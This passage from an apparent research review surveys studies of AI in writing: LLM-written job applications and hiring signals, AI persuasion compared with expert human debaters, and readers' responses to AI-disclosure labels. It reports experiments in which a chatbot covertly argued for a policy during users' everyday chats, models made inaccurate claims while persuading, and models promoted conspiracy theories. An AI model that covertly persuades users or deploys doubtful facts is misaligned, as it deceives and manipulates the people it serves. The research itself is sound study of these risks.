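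3. They inferred ability from effort. If someone spends longer on an application than the likely reward would justify for most people, the model concludes that effort costs that person less and that the person is able.
4. They calculated the average ability of workers at each letter score, which is what a well-informed employer would expect. Scores and ability had a correlation of 0.55.
5. They used employers' choices to estimate the value of ability. An extra SD was worth about $52.
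6. They removed the letters, let workers choose new prices, and simulated whom employers would hire on price and visible traits alone.

In the simulated market, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay falls by 5%, and the chance that a job is filled falls by 1.5%. Workers as a group are 4% worse off. Employers are slightly better off, because lower pay makes up for weaker work.

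Two estimates explain most of this. Reputation and other visible traits account for only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they are poor substitutes for letters. More able workers also tend to require higher minimum pay, so competition on price favours the less able. Able but expensive workers lose the most, and employers hire them 24% less often.

The definition of ability is the weakest part of the model. Someone with time to spare, or with a special interest in one job, would look more able because they put more effort into the letter. The link between effort and five-star work suggests that the measure has some validity, but it does not show that the top fifth would do much better work than the bottom fifth. The model also implies that over a quarter of workers would pay to get a job. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to workers who want to build a reputation, a motive the model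 leaves out.

### Little change or large losses?

The two studies mostly measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Cui and colleagues measured how many jobs employers filled and at what price, while the simulation's large effects were on who got the jobs. Employers could fill the same number of jobs at similar prices with weaker workers, and Cui and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the work apart from completion rates.

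The simulated change in the number of hires is also too small to stand out in a graph of the market over time. In Galdin and Silbert's real data, employers filled jobs about 3% less often after ChatGPT's release, and the completion rate was 1% lower.

The simulation is also an extreme case because it removes all the information employers get from letters. In 2024, real employers still valued a more tailored letter more than half as much as they had before. Able workers' actual losses should therefore be smaller than 19%, if the model is otherwise right.

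The price data do not clearly support or contradict the model. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108 after ChatGPT's release, close to the 5% fall in the simulation, but the average of all bids fell by nearly as much. Stronger price competition should also have helped the lowest bidder, yet the lowest bidder's share of hires fell from 24% to 16%. This drop is not strong evidence against the model, because jobs attracted about twice as many applicants, which makes it harder for any one of them to win.

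Researchers could test the simulation with Freelancer.com's existing records. They could take workers who were active before ChatGPT and check whether those the model rates as most able later won fewer jobs than others with similar reputations. ChatGPT also changed the demand for coding, perhaps more for some workers than for others, which would complicate the comparison.

An experiment would give a clearer answer about the current market. The platform could hide letters from a random half of employers and have experts grade the finished work without knowing which employers had seen letters. If the work was worse without letters, they must still help employers choose, but if it was just as good, employers would lose little by doing without them. Neither result would show how informative letters were in 2021, so researchers also need the older records.

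### Can evaluators still recognise an expert?

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, knew which writers had real experience, so they could measure directly what the Freelancer.com studies had to infer. In 2023 they asked 343 people to write pitches in a field they had worked in and in one they had not. Some wrote job applications in data science and management consulting, and others pitched start-ups in retail and education. Participants first wrote each pitch alone and could then revise it with ChatGPT.

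Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in these fields each judged eight pitches and estimated the chance that the writer was an expert. They knew whether each writer had been able to use ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT improved the pitches but increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. It also raised their demand for costlier evidence, such as a background check, by 6% to 9%.

The loss of accuracy looks smaller in the raw answers from *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, where the average squared error rose only from 0.304 to 0.307, or about 1%. The larger percentages come from a logarithmic scale, on which the drop in confident, correct judgements has a large effect. Evaluators were also poor at the task to begin with. Across all pitches, they gave real experts a 47% chance of being experts and everyone else a 43% chance. Answering 50% every time would have produced a squared error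 of only 0.25.

The effect on evaluators' accuracy depended on whether experts or non-experts gained more from the tool. On average, ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more, which made their pitches harder to tell from experts' pitches. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, it helped experts more, and evaluators became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that these experts knew their field's English terms and could use them to direct the model. An LLM can therefore make writing more informative when it removes a language barrier that had hidden what a person knows.

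### When employers use AI too

Applicants also rely on signals, such as a long, detailed job post, which used to suggest that an employer was serious about hiring. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which an online labour market offered AI drafts of job posts to a random group of new employers. The offer made employers 19% more likely to post a job and cut their writing time by 44%, but did not lead to more hires.

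An earlier draft, Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, gives figures for 181,962 employers who joined in June and July 2023. They imply the following for every 1,000 employers in each group:

| | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Posted a job | 248 | 304 |
| Hired someone | 48 | 48 |

Among employers who were offered an AI draft and then posted a job, about three-quarters accepted the draft, and most changed little. Employers who got the offer received 106,565 more applications in total but made no more hires. Wiles and Horton estimate that, per post, jobseekers lost six times as much as employers saved in writing time.

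They give two reasons for the lower rate of hiring per post. The tool attracted employers who were less committed to hiring, and it made posts more generic, which may have led to worse matches. The totals alone cannot confirm that worse matches played a part, because the original 248 employers could have hired as before if none of the 56 extra employers hired anyone.

In MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, Wiles suggests charging employers a small fee, perhaps ten cents or a dollar, to use the tool. The fee would partly replace the effort of writing a post, which used to discourage employers with no real plan to hire. It would separate serious employers from the others only if the serious ones are more willing to pay, and the experiment did not test this.

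### Who loses when reputation counts for more?

Employers who trust letters less can rely more on a worker's record, which is harder to fake, but this favours people who already have one. Galdin and Silbert estimate that even before ChatGPT, employers valued applicants with high reputations about $87 more than otherwise similar applicants with no previous jobs on the platform. An able newcomer could once make up part of that gap with a well-tailored letter, but such letters now count for less.

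Newcomers also face more competition for attention. After ChatGPT's release, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but employers seriously considered only about 17, up from 12. The platform ranks applicants mainly by reputation, so newcomers' applications are likely to be among those employers never read. Each application became less than half as likely to win a job. AI is only one possible reason for the increase, but a tool that writes a letter in one click makes it easier to apply.

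The shift could do more harm elsewhere. Freelancer.com shows employers every worker's reviews, but first-time jobseekers and university applicants may have no comparable record. Employers and universities might then rely more on the name of a school or a personal recommendation, which would favour people with connections. Neither Freelancer.com study could test this.

Employers can also pay for better information about applicants. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests for more valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a project before offering the rest. A trial would let newcomers with no track record show their ability. But an employer with 63 applicants can try out only a few, and newcomers will still struggle to be among them if employers choose by reputation.

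## Are AI persuaders more effective than people, and how long does the effect last?

A political campaign has to persuade thousands of people, and an AI model can write to all of them at once. Researchers have therefore tested whether text from a model changes opinions more than text from a person.

The first large tests used single messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments conducted with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rated the policy again. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote some of the messages, and ordinary people wrote others. One group read AI messages that a person had picked from a set of five, and a control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. The table shows how many more points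 each kind of message moved support than the control text did.

| Policy | AI message | Human message | AI message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Four other policies | 3.2 | Not tested | Not tested |

The AI and human messages had similar effects, but the experiments could have missed a sizeable difference. On the smoking ban, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.6 points in favour of the human messages to 2.1 points in favour of the AI ones. A gap at either end of that range would be large compared with the messages' effects of about 3.5 points.

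About 94% of people who read an AI message thought a human had written it, but they saw its author as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the human writers.

Later studies of this kind gave mixed results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI was about as persuasive as people on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI wrote one message or held a conversation.

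### From messages to conversations

Unlike a written message, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. The responses came from more than 42,000 people in Britain, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Some participants read a 200-word message, while others chatted with a model for an average of nine minutes. Conversation moved opinions further than a message did, by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that a message moved people about 7 points and a conversation about 10.

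The participants who had a conversation also read much more text, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of a live exchange. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which reports two smaller American studies, found that neither interactive messages nor ones tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the British experiments, tailoring added only 0.4 points on average.

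Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

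The models also made more errors when they used more facts. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to be why the models were persuasive, since a model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive than one simply told to use facts.

If facts are what persuade people in a conversation, a model should have an advantage over any human, because it can produce facts faster than anyone can type.

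### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

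| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better from major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
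| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best experts in each group won up to £1,000, and debaters also earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results. The debaters had chosen the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Even so, the most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

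Eight hours of coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinions rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. When the researchers compared each group only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

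These results come from typed conversations between strangers, which suit a language model better than most professional persuaders. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, and competitive debaters speak to judges. The researchers also set the chat program to block pasting, and typing while waiting for a reply, to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. This also prevented experts from using prepared answers. They could use them in an ordinary text campaign, so the gap between experts and AI might be smaller there.

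Other comparisons are less even. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the human side of the immigration test was a 30-to-60-second video, while participants could chat with the AI for up to 500 seconds. If people respond to the amount of information they receive, that design favours the AI regardless of its skill at persuasion.

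### Is the quantity of information the reason?

In the first experiment, elite debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI limited to the debaters' length and speed, with replies of about 55 words after a 92-second delay. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

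The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of their partner's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 or 7. Conversations lasted as many turns as before, so people leaving early does not explain why the AI lost its advantage.

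Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans.

This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage came from producing more text faster, but weaker evidence that the claims in the text made the difference, because the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once. Long, rapid messages may also leave people less time to think of counterarguments. A better test would compare replies of the same length and speed but with different numbers of checkable claims.

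Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways. Each claim might persuade people a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims.

Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. A persuader who does not care about accuracy therefore loses little persuasive power by using doubtful facts, at least within one conversation.

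### Donations and petitions

Changing someone's answer to a survey is easier than changing what they do. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants chat with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about an unrelated subject. They then gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

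People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

The stakes were low, since participants were giving away £1 they had just received. The experiment also didn't test an AI limited to human speed, so it can't show whether the quantity of information explains the larger donations, though a related study suggests that it may not.

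In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

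How much a version of the chatbot increased support for a petition was only weakly correlated with how much it increased signing. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the correlation was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18.

Those correlations are imprecise. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine every technique raised signing by 23.7 points.

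Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. Someone who already favours nuclear disarmament doesn't need new facts, but may need a prompt to sign. A chatbot can therefore get people to act without changing their minds, and research that measures only opinions will miss this effect.

### How quickly the effect fades

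Most of these figures were measured minutes after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and found that 36% or 42% of the original effect remained, depending on the set of conversations. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections.

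The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and experts. About two-thirds of the participants in the three opinion experiments (2,782 people) rated the proposals again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations.

| | Straight after the conversation | At follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
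| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI's effect had mostly faded but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not. The AI kept 14% of its initial effect and people kept 5%, but the margin of error for people extends to about 26%, so these results don't show that opinion changes last longer when an AI causes them. The AI's remaining effect may have been detectable simply because its initial effect was larger.

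The loss seems to slow over time. If opinions kept 40% of their remaining shift each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. This is a rough check, since the two figures come from different studies and models, but it fits a pattern in which most of the change disappears early and a small part stays.

Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave. The AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7p to 1.4p, and the remaining 1.4p could be due to chance.

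Conversations about conspiracy theories have had much longer-lasting effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes in total. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second.

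The researchers surveyed participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and belief had not significantly changed since the conversation ended. About 14% did not respond. Even if all of them had returned to their old beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

One possible reason this change lasts, when opinions on policy drift back within a month, is that the chatbot answered the particular evidence each believer had given, so the person lost their own reasons for the belief. Another is that few people hear fresh arguments for an obscure conspiracy theory in a typical month, whereas they keep hearing arguments about tax or immigration in the news. The experiments do not test either explanation.

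The truth of the arguments probably doesn't fully explain why AI is persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models that argued for the theory raised belief in it substantially, just as models that argued against it lowered belief. The increase disappeared when an AI later corrected the false claims, so a change in belief may last only until someone challenges it.

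Effects on other outcomes vary just as much in how long they last. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats chatted with a bot that played a typical Republican. Their warmth towards Republicans rose by 0.46 SD, but a week later the effect was 0.05 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a gain in intellectual humility among 400 people that had not faded at all after two weeks. A much smaller study of about 50 people, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), also found an effect that lasted two weeks. Two weeks is a short time, but the difference between these results and the one for warmth suggests that persistence depends heavily on what the conversation is meant to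 change.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers arranged the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued for one side while people used it for their own purposes.

Researchers built a general-purpose assistant, similar to ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In the first group, the assistant argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The second group used an unmodified assistant. The third group also used an unmodified assistant, but at the end of the eight-week experiment they had one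 conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert assistant shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

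Part of the reason is that users seldom saw the covert arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics about money to every user's home screen, which raised the share to 60%. Over the whole period, basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

But rarity explains only a small part of the gap. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the access effect by that share gives the usage effect:

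0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Reaching everyone would therefore have only doubled the effect, leaving it at about a fifth of that of the open conversation.

The covert arguments were also brief. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. That fits the evidence that people respond to the quantity of information, since a passing remark in a chat about household budgets contains little.

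The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks before the survey. Among those who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the usage effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. These people may differ from the rest, so the figure is only a guide, but it suggests that fading also accounts for some of the gap.

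Repeated persuasion did not make up for this. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier chats to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of users with the highest predictions had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

Some users also noticed that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Users of the modified assistant rated it 0.13 SD higher for trying to persuade them than users of the unmodified one did, and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users might change more minds but would also lose more users.

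### Attention, forced exposure and topic

Participants in most persuasion experiments are paid to discuss an issue that someone else chose. Once they start, many seem happy to continue. In the 2025 British experiments, they could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but stayed for seven on average. Getting people to start is the harder task for a campaign. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting.

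The cost of getting attention removes much of AI's price advantage. Simon cites an estimate that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful, but far smaller than the difference in cost between a chatbot and a paid canvasser might suggest. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns in the 2026 midterms were experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters.

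Tadepalli argues that if AI persuaded people as well in practice as it does in experiments, the effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This is a fair challenge to the most alarming predictions, but a shift of one or two points would be hard to detect in election results without a randomised comparison.

The covert assistant was much more persuasive in a side experiment where the researchers chose the topic. During the four weeks before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with it, and for half of them it presented social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 SD, five times the covert effect on basic income, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. The comparison is inexact because the topics differed, but the platform and style of persuasion were similar.

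Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right when a company secretly instructs its chatbot to favour a policy. It is less clearly right when a campaign's bot openly texts voters, or when people ask a chatbot how to vote. Those conversations are closer to the open conversation that moved opinions by 0.36 SD, although people who choose to talk about politics may have firmer views than the average participant.

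Opinions on some topics are also easier to change than on others. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have fixed opinions about it, so covert persuasion on a more divisive issue might have had even less effect. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the AI messages changed support for an assault weapons ban half as much as support for a smoking ban. Views of candidates seem harder to change than views of policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American part of the election study, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. If a third of that shift lasted a month, about 1.3 points would remain on election day from a conversation in early October.

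## Do readers react differently when they know AI was involved?

In most of the persuasion experiments, people did not know they were reading AI-written text. They might react differently if they recognised it as AI-written or were told. But they might also rate the text lower and still accept its argument or click on its link, so studies need to test recognition, ratings and behaviour separately.

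### Can readers tell?

Without a label, most readers do little better than guess. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment from November 2026 in which two models refined six real posts from before 2020, using four different prompts. Each of 214 LinkedIn users rated one original post and refined versions of three others, then judged whether a human had written each one without AI. They were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time and otherwise undecided. When unsure, they tended to assume a human author, so they recognised 67% of the originals but only 43% of the refined posts. Telling the models not to sound like AI did not make their posts harder to spot, as readers identified 45% of those posts, compared with 39% when the prompt was simply to refine the text.

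Other groups are about as bad at telling AI text from human text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers guessed who wrote news passages, and their average guesses for human and machine text differed by only 0.04 SD. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

People who regularly write with LLMs can be much better than other readers at recognizing AI text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports that the majority vote of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 non-fiction articles. Paraphrasing the AI text did not fool them. More readers may learn to do this as more people use LLMs.

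Outside experiments, readers can also use information beyond the text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) catalogues the reasons people give when they identify real writing as AI-generated. They cited a pattern of AI use by the same person 1,309 times, compared with only 83 times for declared AI use.

Before mentioning AI, Joos and colleagues also asked readers how trustworthy and transparent each post seemed. Refinement changed the average ratings by less than 0.02 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence intervals run from −0.09 to 0.13 for trustworthiness and from −0.11 to 0.14 for transparency, so the study could have missed a change of about a tenth of a point, but probably not a much larger one. The researchers had designed the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD.

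The results behind that average varied with the model and the prompt. Posts refined by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.18 points higher for trustworthiness than those refined by Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. Posts also scored higher when the prompt asked the model to add an idea of its own, although the author had never checked that idea. The study used only six original posts, so the results may not hold for other subjects.

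### A bonus for humans or a penalty for AI?

If people rate a text higher when they think a human wrote it than when they think AI did, they could be giving humans extra credit or marking AI down. Comparing the two labels cannot show which. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) separated these explanations by including readers who saw no label.

In one experiment, GPT-4 and ten professionals from a large consulting firm wrote short product adverts and campaign messages. Some texts were written by a professional or the model alone. For the rest, either the professional or the model wrote the final version after seeing the other's draft. About 1,200 people then rated ten texts each, and each person's ten texts had all been produced in the same way. A third of the people were told nothing about AI, a third were told that humans, AI or both might have written the texts,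 and a third were told exactly who had written them.

Readers who heard nothing about AI preferred GPT-4's texts to the professionals', by 5.29 to 4.93 on a seven-point satisfaction scale. Knowing that a professional had written a text raised satisfaction by 0.09 points and the price people said they would pay by about 20%. Knowing that GPT-4 had written it lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points and the price by 1%, but both decreases could be due to chance. The professionals' prestige does not seem to explain why readers valued their texts more when told who wrote them, because the partly informed readers also knew that top professionals had written some of the texts but did not rate the human ones any higher.

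The gain in satisfaction is uncertain because it is smaller than the margin of error, which the study's own comparison of human and AI texts implies is about 0.12 points for groups of this size. The true margin is probably larger, because this estimate treats ten ratings from one person as independent. The effect on price is stronger evidence of a preference for human work. Texts that GPT-4 had finished from a professional's draft also gained 0.08 points when readers knew their origin, almost as much as purely human ones, though this could be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that the AI label did little harm than that readers favor only purely human work when they know a text's origin.

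### Labels on policy messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether labeling a message as AI-generated changes how much it persuades, in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. AI wrote every message (GPT-4o, according to Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint). One group read that the author was an "expert AI model", another that it was a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

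The label was believed by 95% of people told that AI wrote the message and 89% of those told that a human did. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Messages with the AI label had almost the same effect as unlabelled ones, with a difference of 0.1 points (95% confidence interval: −1.7 to 2.0). Given that interval, the label could have removed up to about a fifth of an unlabelled message's effect. Messages with the AI label moved opinions 1.0 point less than those with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). The exception was older participants, whose opinions moved 3.1 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

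A plain "AI-generated" label might reduce persuasion more than one that calls the model an expert. The messages also relied on facts and evidence, which readers may accept from any source. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes a study in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. In another study it reviews, with 554 people, a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human.

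### When readers also judge the writer

Disclosing AI use seems to lower readers' opinion of a text more when they care about the person behind it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. People rated a piece lower when they believed AI had written it or helped with it, partly because it seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. ChatGPT had written the samples, so the drop came from what readers believed. But the comparison was with work people thought a human had written alone, so part of the gap could be a bonus for human authors.

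Readers can also lose trust in the writer. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people trusted others less when those others admitted using AI. The university also reports that trust falls even more when someone doesn't disclose their AI use and is later exposed.

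*When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (2026), a systematic review, finds no consistent effect of AI authorship on whether people believe a news article. Effects on trust were more often null or negative than positive. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that readers doubted labeled headlines even when they were true or written by humans, because they assumed that AI had written them entirely. A label saying that AI only corrected the grammar might therefore cause less doubt.

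### What people do when they are told

In the abstract-editing trial, knowing that AI wrote a draft did not make people check it more thoroughly. Hazra and colleagues found that authors changed an average of 245 characters in an AI-written abstract when they did not know its source and 211 when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. With human-written abstracts, the average fell more clearly when authors knew the source, from 310 to 248, which may reflect respect for another author's work. However, the two reductions do not differ reliably.

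In *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, He, Huang and Meng describe a field experiment they ran in June and July 2023 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They published shampoo adverts, each shown about 48,000 times. Some opened with a statement that ChatGPT had written the text, alone or with a human.

Disclosing AI involvement increased responses by 48% for adverts written by ChatGPT and by 31% for those written jointly by people and ChatGPT, compared with the same text unlabelled. These increases were small in absolute terms. About 0.25% of views led to a response without the label, compared with 0.38% for labelled ChatGPT adverts and 0.30% for labelled joint ones.

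Most of the extra responses were clicks to read the rest of the post, and likes showed no clear increase. The researchers suggest that people were curious about ChatGPT, which was still new. The label may also have caused some clicks by pushing the advert's text out of sight, since it sat at the top and Weibo shows only the first five lines of a post. Within days, Weibo banned labels on posts written by ChatGPT, so the study had only 82 labelled posts and could not test whether the interest would fade.

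The researchers also surveyed 1,055 people, who scored the adverts. Labels saying who wrote each advert raised scores by 3% for ChatGPT's texts, 4% for human texts and 5% for joint texts. The increase for human texts fits Zhang and Gosline's result, but since all three labels raised scores, readers may simply have liked knowing who wrote the adverts.

In a field test reported in The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, adverts with disclosed AI images had a click-through rate 31.5% lower than unlabelled human-made ones. Without a label, adverts made entirely by AI did 19% better than the human-made ones. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on AI images in social media posts reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations and willingness to share them by 0.11 to 0.15. People often treat a picture as evidence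 of what a product or event looked like, and an AI label undermines that evidence. They rely less on an advert's wording as evidence, so these results are a poor guide to how readers react to labelled text.

### What this means for blind studies

Most of the studies of quality and persuasion, including those by Noy and Zhang, Doshi and Hauser, and Röttger and colleagues, kept readers unaware of AI's role. Their results therefore apply to cases where AI use is neither disclosed nor suspected. How well they apply when readers know or suspect that AI was involved depends on what those readers are judging.

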